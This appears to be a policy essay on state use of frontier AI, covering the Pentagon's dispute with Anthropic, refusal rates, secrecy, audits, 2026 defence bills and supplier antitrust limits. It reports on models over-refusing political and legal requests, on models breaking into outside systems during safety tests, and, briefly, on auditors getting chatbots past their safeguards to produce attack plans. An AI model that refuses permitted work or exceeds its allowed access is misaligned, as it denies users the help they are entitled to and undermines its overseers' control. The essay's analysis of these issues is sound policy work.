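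Refusals can also protect rulers from citizens. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, asked ten commercial models to write political criticism. The models refused 34% of requests about restrictive countries and 14% of requests about permissive ones. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) found that models refuse to help people get around rules even when the authority behind the rules is illegitimate. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) shows that Chinese-developed models refuse more often when an otherwise identical political request concerns China. These models are also reluctant to help people organise, even for a peaceful rally in support of the government.

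A lawful army has reason to want fewer refusals, because an officer who gets no answer about how to treat detainees may be more likely to break the law. *ARMOR 2025* (2026), a benchmark for military uses of language models, counts a refusal as a failure. None of the models it covers refused more than 1.7% of questions, but the refusals tended to involve serious matters, such as the treatment of detainees.

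An army could avoid most of this conflict by asking for a model that answers questions about the law of war but still refuses to help overthrow the government. Such a narrow refusal would place almost no restriction on an honest commander. Training a model to refuse this narrowly would be hard, though, because Hall's coding tests suggest that models often fail to act on clear signs of what their work is for.

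How many people an agency replaces with AI probably matters more than how often its model refuses. People who carry out an operation can disobey orders even if the model complies. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a warning of incoming American missiles was a false alarm. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) asks whether AI systems in control of dangerous weapons would leave room for this kind of disobedience. It suggests that countries should insist that their enemies keep humans in control too.

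### Are elected governments more accountable than companies?

The Pentagon's Emil Michael drew a different lesson from the dispute with Anthropic, saying that no single company should control "the rules and the policies of the United States military". *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026), which quotes him, criticizes the Pentagon but also treats the dispute as a sign that Silicon Valley has too much influence over how the country fights.

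Michael's principle is sound, because voters can remove a president but not a company's executives. If executives might also plot a coup, a government could prevent one by inspecting their models for secret loyalties. But inspecting a model doesn't require the right to use it for any lawful purpose.

The argument also assumes that voters and courts learn what the government does. Sometimes they do, as when a judge in California ruled against the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic. But nine months after the strike on the school in Minab, the Pentagon still hadn't published its findings, so Americans voted in the midterm elections without them. Voters know even less about secret surveillance.

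The type of government matters even more. A Chinese developer can't rely on an independent court or an opposition party to stop an intelligence agency from misusing its model. Democracies can change, and a permissive contract signed under one president may still be in force under the next. Accountability is therefore a good reason to let an elected government overrule a company publicly, but a much weaker reason to let its agencies do so secretly.

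### Does secrecy hide failures?

By August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed that their models had broken into another organisation's systems during safety tests. According to Fortune (2026), a testing contractor called Irregular had set up Meta's test incorrectly, which gave the model internet access. Because Meta disclosed this, other companies could check whether their own tests had the same weakness.

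If such a failure happened on a classified network, the developer might never hear about it. Government-tuned models are versions of commercial ones, so they probably share some of their faults. There is no well-documented public case of secrecy allowing a known AI fault to spread, but secrecy would also make such a case hard to discover. The danger is plausible, but nobody outside government can estimate its size.

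Secret tests cause a similar problem. Semafor points out that governments don't use secret methods to approve medicines or test car safety, but suggests that the White House has little to hide yet because officials are still working out how to evaluate these models. If so, officials could publish their draft methods and let researchers correct them.

Some government testing is public. Investigators from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, got ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to help produce detailed plans for terrorist attacks, despite the companies' safeguards (Dille, 2026, *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds*). This is good evidence that governments should test models independently, and the tester here was an auditor with no military use for the models.

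Congress may also improve oversight inside the Pentagon. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a proposal for new reporting requirements for large AI contractors, which could help officials learn about faults the companies find. Developers would still need a way to learn about faults that only the military sees.

### Can governments protect AI better than companies?

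Companies probably need government help to stop a determined foreign state from stealing their model weights. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites research by RAND, a policy institute, which found that preventing such theft may be impossible without that help. Intelligence agencies can, for example, warn a company about a planned attack or a suspicious employee.

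Governments also lose secrets. In 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools taken from the NSA. The WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals, used one of them. The evidence is therefore much stronger for government help with security than for the idea that model weights are safe once an agency has them.

*Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), written at Los Alamos, a US nuclear-weapons laboratory, argues for closer partnerships between AI companies and the national security agencies. It argues that the government must try out AI's most dangerous uses on a large scale to know what an enemy might discover. But it acknowledges that the government lacks the computing infrastructure and flexible purchasing rules to use the strongest models widely. The state's main advantage is its secret knowledge of weapons and spies,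 which it can use to help a company without taking over the company's work.

### Do defenders get to repair their systems first?

The case for early access is strongest in cybersecurity. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, Anthropic reported that a preview of its most advanced model had found critical flaws in every major operating system and browser. If the makers of that software can use the model before criminals have anything similar, they can fix many of the flaws first.

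The head start is real but may be short. Kimi K3, the open-weight Chinese model, was well behind the leading closed models in the joint British and American tests, but it scored 32% on the browser-attack benchmark, compared with 24% for the previous best open-weight model.

Early access also helps only organisations that can act on the results. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that models may already be finding flaws faster than people can fix them, and that most successful break-ins still exploit basic failings such as old, unpatched software. A hospital with no one to install updates won't benefit much from a longer list of flaws. Governments can also limit how many defenders get access, which makes leaks less likely but leaves more systems unpatched. Westword reports that the White House objected when Anthropic wanted to give more organisations access to Mythos.

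A further problem is that the US government can cut off allied countries' access. When it imposed export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026, businesses and government users in those countries suddenly lost access and had no contractual remedy. The controls may have kept the models from some enemies, but they also deprived allies of a defensive tool.

Most allies can't solve this by building their own frontier models. The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power for frontier AI, and the cost of staying at the frontier multiplies by 2 to 3.5 each year. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that allies negotiate guaranteed access, run models on their own computers, pool resources with neighbours and keep open-weight models as a backup. Guaranteed access would be valuable, but the US government might break the guarantee in an emergency. It can't delete an open-weight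 model that an ally has already downloaded. However, many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, which creates political problems.

### Does military demand speed up a race?

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* predicts that commanders will come to see AI as faster and cheaper than human operators, and that refusing to adopt it will look irresponsible. If rival armies think the same way, each has a reason to adopt new models before it understands them. A company that wanted to pause would then have to tell its military customer that an enemy might get ahead.

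Hegseth's 30-day target for deploying new models is good evidence that the Pentagon is in a hurry. It is harder to show that military demand drives the companies, because commercial investors are paying for most of their AI development. The Pentagon had apparently committed roughly $2 million under OpenAI's prototype agreement, while Microsoft and OpenAI were discussing a $100 billion computer, according to Generous and colleagues.

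The military could still influence AI safety politically. If officials see AI as a contest with China, they have less reason to support a pause or impose safety rules that slow American companies. After models hacked other organisations during tests in 2026, an official told Cybersecurity Dive that the administration was still focused on innovation and didn't want "the bureaucrats to define this space".

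But the same administration slowed several releases. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) calls the administration's move towards testing a sharp change from its earlier preference for fast innovation without guardrails. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) links the change to models, especially Mythos, that are very good at finding security flaws. Officials who learn what a model can do may become more cautious, which is an argument for giving them information early.

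Those measures mainly delayed access for the public and foreigners. They didn't stop companies from training stronger models, and the NSA was reportedly using Mythos when most people couldn't. A government can therefore slow public releases while speeding up military adoption. The claim that military customers make companies less willing to pause is still mostly a forecast.

### What happens when a careful supplier leaves?

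The Pentagon found other suppliers when Anthropic refused its terms. Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* that ChatGPT and Grok joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil at the end of August. Michael told reporters that Maven users liked the newer ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok "way faster than both of them" (Vincent, 2026).

Toh and Mullins wrote in late October that it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* explains that officials can swap one model for another in minutes, but people who have learned to rely on the old one need much longer to adjust. A supplier that leaves can therefore cause some disruption and delay, but it can't stop the military from using AI.

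It is less certain that the replacements are less careful. In Hall's tests, ChatGPT resisted direct authoritarian requests as well as Claude did, while Grok was much more compliant. The tests used commercial versions, and the military ones may behave differently. The replacement argument is therefore stronger if Anthropic's work goes to xAI than if it goes to OpenAI. The argument could also justify almost anything, since every supplier can say that someone worse would take the contract.

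How the Pentagon treats a company that refuses may affect other suppliers more than the refusal does. Altman warned the Pentagon that designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk would have a chilling effect, according to *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, said in the same article that the right response was "to just cancel the contract and walk away". The Pentagon could have changed suppliers either way, but cancelling the contract would have given other companies less reason to fear stating a limit.

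The best evidence against a chilling effect on suppliers is that OpenAI stated limits on the same day. Tom's Hardware overstated the similarity when it called OpenAI's conditions "functionally identical" to Anthropic's. Suppliers may have learned only that they can state limits if the government gets to interpret them.

Companies that keep quiet leave no record, so nobody can count them. Silence would be especially dangerous when a supplier restricts its model's use because of a technical weakness. If a supplier knows that its model often mistakes ambulances for military lorries, the Pentagon needs to know before a battle. A supplier that expects punishment for objecting may play down the problem or leave it for the testers to find.

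### Would one state-run project be safer?

Some researchers have considered going much further and merging the leading AI companies' work into one state-controlled project. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists ways the United States could do this, including nationalising companies, building its own project or forming a public-private partnership. The project would probably have to absorb friendly developers and block hostile ones. None of this has happened, so arguments about its effects are forecasts.

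The main attraction of merging American AI companies into one project is that they would no longer race each other. The government could also concentrate its best security experts there. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) finds both benefits uncertain. China might respond by speeding up its own work and trying harder to steal the model weights, and the government could impose strict security rules on several companies without merging them. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at almost any mental task.)

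Forethought stresses that it is very unsure, but its best guess is that a single Western project would do more harm than good because it would concentrate too much power. No competing Western laboratory would have the skill and motive to expose a secret loyalty in a model or a misleading safety test. The public might also get worse access to advanced AI, because the project wouldn't have to compete for customers. Forethought's concern about power seems stronger than the case for merging, especially since governments haven't yet tried strict regulation of several projects for long.

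An allied project might spread control more widely. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies that could get the most advanced chips first. Allies with a formal share in the project would be harder to cut off than ordinary customers. The paper acknowledges that this would still concentrate power by reducing perhaps four leading projects to one, and US leadership would leave the US government with much of that power.

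Hastings-Woodhouse doesn't take a position on whether to centralise, but suggests ways to make a centralised project less dangerous. Technical staff would have a protected way to object and could trigger an emergency pause. Congress would give a board of experts the legal authority to forbid the project to train a new model. These precautions are sensible, and Congress would need to write them into law before the project began. Forethought asks what would stop the project from ignoring its checks once it had enormous power. The board would be poorly placed to do so if its members depended on the president for their jobs.

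## Who should set the limits on state use?

Congress is the best body to decide what the American military may do with AI, because its laws bind the Pentagon whichever company supplies the model. But a law does little to limit use on a secret network unless someone outside the chain of command can see what officials ask the model to do. The main bills of 2026 set many rules for the Pentagon but give outsiders few ways to check whether it follows them.

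### The Pentagon, a company or Congress?

In February 2026 the policy analyst Daniel Castro asked whether the executive branch, private vendors or Congress should set the limits on military AI (ITIF, *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute*, 2026). Vendors can either write limits into a contract or build them into the model, so there are four possible answers.

The Pentagon argues that existing law already sets the limits and that elected officials apply them. Lawfare quotes Emil Michael calling Anthropic's position "undemocratic" and saying no company would "dictate a new set of policies above and beyond what Congress has passed". *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules* (Rozenshtein, 2026) similarly objects to a company veto, on the grounds that nobody would want Lockheed Martin to sell the military an F-35 fighter and then choose its missions.

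Rozenshtein also accepts the reply that a company may choose its customers and terms. Lockheed doesn't have to sell the jet, and the Pentagon doesn't have to buy one that comes with conditions. On this view, Anthropic can keep its restrictions and lose the business, and the Pentagon can find another vendor.

These two principles conflict less than they seem to. The F-35 objection is strong against a company that wants to approve missions one at a time, or that could switch off a model halfway through one. It is much weaker against a company that states its limits before the sale, because the Pentagon can read them and decline to buy. But both sides have to be able to refuse a deal, and in February neither could easily do so, because the Pentagon had come to depend on Claude and was threatening to punish Anthropic for refusing.

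Even a company that is free to refuse can't achieve much alone. Rozenshtein predicted that if Anthropic held firm, the government would get unconstrained AI from someone else, and by May the Pentagon had classified-network agreements with eight other companies. According to an article in DefenseScoop (2026), ordinary government contracts also aren't designed to settle disputes about basic rules.

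A contract's limits may also come from rules that the customer controls. On a Lawfare podcast in March, Rozenshtein suggested that OpenAI might sincerely believe a Pentagon guideline protected it, while the Pentagon was content because it could change the guideline. OpenAI says its contract prevents this.

Limits built into a model have the advantage of taking effect when a request is made, so nobody has to discover a breach afterwards. Rozenshtein objects to companies constraining the government through product design, and the objection has some merit. Nobody can read a model's weights the way voters can read a law or the Pentagon can read a contract. If the model refuses an official's lawful request, the official may have nobody to appeal to.

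Rozenshtein argues that Congress should set the limits, partly because only legislation survives a change of supplier or president, and partly because legislators have the job of settling difficult political trade-offs. Autonomous weapons might reduce casualties in some battles, and AI analysis of public information might expose real threats, but reasonable people disagree about the trade-offs. To test the argument without reference to Trump, Rozenshtein imagines a president in 2029 whose supplier, xAI, refuses to support asylum processing or civil-rights enforcement. That president should be able to drop xAI, so a defence of Anthropic can't give every supplier a right to the government's business.

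Michael's appeal to "what Congress has passed" supports Rozenshtein's conclusion better than his own, because Congress had required reports and set up committees but made few rules about what the military may do with AI. Rozenshtein argues that Hegseth would never have threatened to use the Defense Production Act if Congress had legislated on weapons and surveillance. That seems too optimistic, since a permissive law wouldn't have satisfied Anthropic. Rozenshtein also doesn't trust this administration to stay within existing law, and a new statute would depend on the same officials to obey it in secret.

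| Who sets the limit | How would anyone find a breach? | What could happen next? | How does it fail? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon, under existing law | Agency lawyers, inspectors general, or a lawsuit if a victim finds out | Discipline, prosecution or a court order | The Pentagon interprets the law in secret and can rewrite its own policies |
| A supplier, by contract | Monitoring, a contractor's tip or the press | A complaint, suspension or termination | The Pentagon punishes the supplier or replaces it |
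| A supplier, by technical design | The model or a filter detects the request | The system refuses or blocks it | It blocks lawful work, or officials use another model |
| Congress | Reports, audits, hearings and whistleblowers | Funding cuts, tighter laws, or prosecution if the breach is a crime | Congress acts slowly and relies on the executive for secret facts |

### What would the 2026 bills change?

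Politicians in both parties criticised the Pentagon's ultimatum. Republican senator Thom Tillis called the public quarrel "sophomoric" and said Congress needed to weigh in on a tool that could enable mass surveillance, according to Axios' *Congress rips Pentagon over "sophomoric" Anthropic fight* (2026). By March, Democrat Adam Schiff was drafting limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance that he hoped to put in the annual defence bill, Axios' *Dems drafting AI guardrails for autonomous weapons, domestic spying* (2026) reported.

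Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) compares six bills that senators introduced in May and June:

- Elissa Slotkin's bill would ban AI from decisions to launch nuclear weapons, from monitoring or profiling people in the United States, and from using lethal force without human judgment. The defense secretary could waive the weapons ban in "extraordinary circumstances" if the system made no more errors than a trained person.
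- Schiff's bill would make a designated commander accountable for each attack or type of attack, and would require tests with a realistic civilian presence.
- Chris Coons and Jack Reed's bill would require testing and certification. It exempts some weapons that the secretary considers "safer and more reliable", provided that a person supervises them continuously and Congress doesn't object.
- Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would require audit records for the most consequential uses, but would let the Pentagon delay telling Congress about some of them.
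- Mark Kelly's bill would make the Pentagon keep records of targeting decisions.
- Kelly and Tom Cotton's bill would make the Pentagon study whether troops lose skills and judgment when they rely on AI.

The Senate's draft of the defence bill draws on most of these. It includes Slotkin's three bans but not her waiver. Commanders or operators would have to be able to supervise and stop a weapon. The Pentagon would also have to test autonomous weapons and targeting software in realistic conditions, train staff to question and override them, and keep a record of failures.

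The Senate bills would be an improvement because the Pentagon couldn't remove their rules by rewriting a directive. But the weapons ban covers only lethal force without "appropriate" human judgment, the same flexible word the Pentagon's directive uses, and the bills don't specify how much time an officer needs to judge each target. A system like Maven, which recommends targets and leaves the attack to people, would be subject to the testing and training rules but probably not the ban. The bills also don't require a review of AI's part in a strike that kills civilians, so they would have added little to what the public knows about Minab.

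The surveillance ban could change more, because existing law may let a Pentagon agency profile a million residents from purchased data. A clear ban on profiling people in the United States would stop that, but the Senate's draft prohibits only certain kinds of domestic surveillance, so its effect depends on the exceptions. Because the draft regulates the Pentagon, it could cover the NSA but not the FBI.

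The House version is weaker. According to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), it would create a programme for reporting AI failures and flaws and give the Pentagon a year to update its policy on autonomous weapons. Most usefully, the new policy would also have to cover software that recommends targets or otherwise influences decisions to use force.

Neither version is law yet. On 14 July Senate Democrats blocked the Senate's bill over the Iran war (CBS News, *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections*, 2026). Eight days later the House passed its version 216 to 212, under a rule that attached it to a disputed voting bill stalled in the Senate. *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026) describes both votes. By mid-October only a committee had passed the Senate's version (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in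 the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026).

In July, Just Security called it "highly likely" that some of these safeguards would become law in 2026. It also predicted that the full Senate would pass its bill within about a week, but the Senate did not. Negotiators usually produce a compromise for votes in December or January, and they could still drop the Senate's bans.

The six bills mainly concern how the Pentagon uses AI, not how it may treat a company that refuses its terms. Congress could address this by amending the 2018 supply-chain law to specify that openly refusing a contract term doesn't count as manipulating a product. The Pentagon could still stop buying from a supplier that refused, but it would need evidence of something worse before calling that supplier a security risk.

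H.R. 7688, the House bill to renew the Defense Production Act, would limit compulsory orders to declared emergencies. It wouldn't settle what the president can compel, such as whether he can override a company's usage policy or order it to retrain a model. According to the Congressional Research Service, the bill would also raise the maximum fine for withholding information from $10,000 to $100,000. The higher fine would still be trivial for a frontier AI lab.

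### Would any of this work in secret?

A remedy for one kind of secrecy may be useless against another. Redactions hide a contract's terms, as in the blacked-out oversight section of OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon. A classified network hides what officials do with the model, and a secret order hides that the government has demanded anything.

| Proposal | Redacted contract | Model on a classified network | Secret order |
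|---|---|---|---|
| Bans in the Senate's defence bill | Apply whatever the contract permits | Apply, but someone has to notice a breach | Limit what the Pentagon does with the model, not the order itself |
| H.R. 7688 | No | No | Partly, for orders under the Defense Production Act |
| Publishing contract terms | Yes | No | No |
| Cleared independent auditors | Yes | Yes, if they can read the logs | Only if Congress gives them access to orders |
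| Inspectors general | Yes | Yes, unless the secretary blocks them | Yes, with the same exception |
| Counts of government requests | No | No | Partly, because they reveal a number but not the contents |
| Whistleblower protection | Partly | Yes, if a witness comes forward | Partly, if the witness may tell Congress |

Congress has already found a workable compromise on publication. Basumallik and colleagues explain that when the Pentagon waives its review of an autonomous weapon, its notice to Congress must be unclassified but may include a classified annex. Congress could require the same for AI contracts and have the unclassified part published. That part would contain the permitted uses, the supplier's power to suspend service and the oversight arrangements, while the annex could describe the operations that the model supports. OpenAI has published some of its clauses without any known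 harm to security, so it's hard to see why the Pentagon needs to keep all the others secret.

Even if the terms were published, checking whether officials follow them would require someone to read the logs of what they asked the model. Congress could give independent auditors security clearances and access to these logs, and require them to publish the number and type of violations. The Government Accountability Office would be a natural choice, since it works for Congress and has already tested chatbots. The Pentagon could fairly object that every new reader might leak secrets, but it accepts that risk when it gives contractors' engineers access.

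Auditors would detect misuse on a classified network better than any other proposal here. They would fail if the Pentagon could choose them or decide which logs they saw. They would also need someone to have kept logs, so the record-keeping rules in the Kelly and Gillibrand bills matter more than they might seem to.

The reviews Congress has already ordered are a poor substitute for this. The Pentagon has until January 2028 to assess its major AI systems, and a system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year. Basumallik and colleagues warn that some of the most powerful systems may have few users. A system used only by a targeting cell of 40 people could escape the assessment. Intelligence agencies must also track the safety and accountability of their own AI, according to Lawfare, but an agency with something to hide should not be the one checking.

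Inspectors general already have clearances and can demand documents, so they could start at once. But the defense secretary can stop the Pentagon's inspector general from investigating intelligence matters or sensitive operational plans, although Congress must then be notified. The president can also remove inspectors general, as Trump did in January 2025 when he dismissed the Pentagon's and more than a dozen others. Inspectors general are therefore useful against misconduct by a single office but much less reliable against something the secretary or the president wants.

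A bill from Senators Jim Banks and Gillibrand would make large AI contractors report stolen model weights within 72 hours of discovering the theft, and worrying model behaviour within seven days of finding that it is serious, Vincent reports. They would also have to certify every 90 days that their information was still accurate. These rules would give the Pentagon more information about its suppliers but would not make the Pentagon itself more transparent. The bill covers companies with AI deals worth at least $100 million, so its effect could depend on whether officials count a deal's maximum value or the much smaller sum that the Pentagon may have committed.

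Whistleblowers could reveal misuse that no report mentions. The most likely witnesses are officials and the engineers with security clearances whom companies like OpenAI place alongside them. American law protects employees of defence contractors from retaliation if they report lawbreaking on a contract to an inspector general or Congress, but it doesn't let them give classified information to the press. If the contract allows "any lawful use", an engineer who sees an agency profile a whole city may have nothing illegal to report. Congress could protect staff who tell its committees about any use that a contract or a published policy prohibits, even if no law does.

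Secret orders are the hardest case, because the people who know about them often can't discuss them. More precise counts of national-security demands would help a little, because a company could then say whether it had received any. But a count wouldn't show whether the company had been ordered to hand over a customer's name or to retrain a model.

H.R. 7688 would require agencies to list each year the compulsory orders they issue under the Defense Production Act, and would create a dashboard of all actions under the act. Congress could extend this to any order to supply or alter a model, whichever law the government used. It could also require agencies to tell its committees about each order within 30 days, let the company object before a judge, and end any secrecy after a fixed period unless the judge extended it. An agency could still break the law and conceal an order, but only if the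 company also kept quiet.

*Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (O'Keefe, 2026) proposes that the executive branch get congressional approval before it deploys advanced AI in the functions most prone to abuse. This would let Congress decide before any harm occurred, without waiting for a leak. But Congress can take months to pass even a routine bill, and the public would learn little from a secret vote. Prior approval would make sense for a short list of uses, such as domestic surveillance, where a delay does less harm than a mistake.

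### Could suppliers agree on common limits?

The Pentagon could replace Anthropic because other companies accepted different terms. If every frontier laboratory had refused the same two uses, the Pentagon would have had no comparable supplier. But American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict competition, and a joint refusal to sell except on certain terms could violate that law.

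Good motives might not make such an agreement legal. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers had agreed not to bid against each other on price. They argued that cheap work would endanger the public, but the Supreme Court rejected that defence. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), lawyers in Washington had jointly stopped taking new cases for poor defendants until the city paid them more. The Court held that this was illegal, even though the customer was a government and the lawyers had a political message.

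Both cases involved prices, so AI companies could argue that a shared ban on autonomous weapons is different. A court might then weigh the agreement's benefits against its harm to competition. The Pentagon would still have a strong argument that the companies had conspired to withhold a service it wanted to buy. The companies would face much less legal risk if each adopted a policy independently, even if the policies turned out alike.

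Congress could also grant an antitrust exemption. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators secured a narrow one for AI companies in the defence bill earlier in 2026. The final bill may not include it, and an exemption for safety talks wouldn't necessarily protect a joint refusal to sell. The Defense Production Act also gives an antitrust defence to companies that join a government-sponsored voluntary agreement, but a president is unlikely to sponsor an agreement that limits their own military.

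An agreement among AI companies to refuse together, even if legal, would make the Pentagon's objection to a company veto much stronger. One company's refusal is easy to defend because the government can buy elsewhere, but if four refuse together, their executives are in effect making national policy. The companies could more easily justify sharing evidence, such as how often their models mistake a school for a military target, and giving it to Congress before it votes on the limits.
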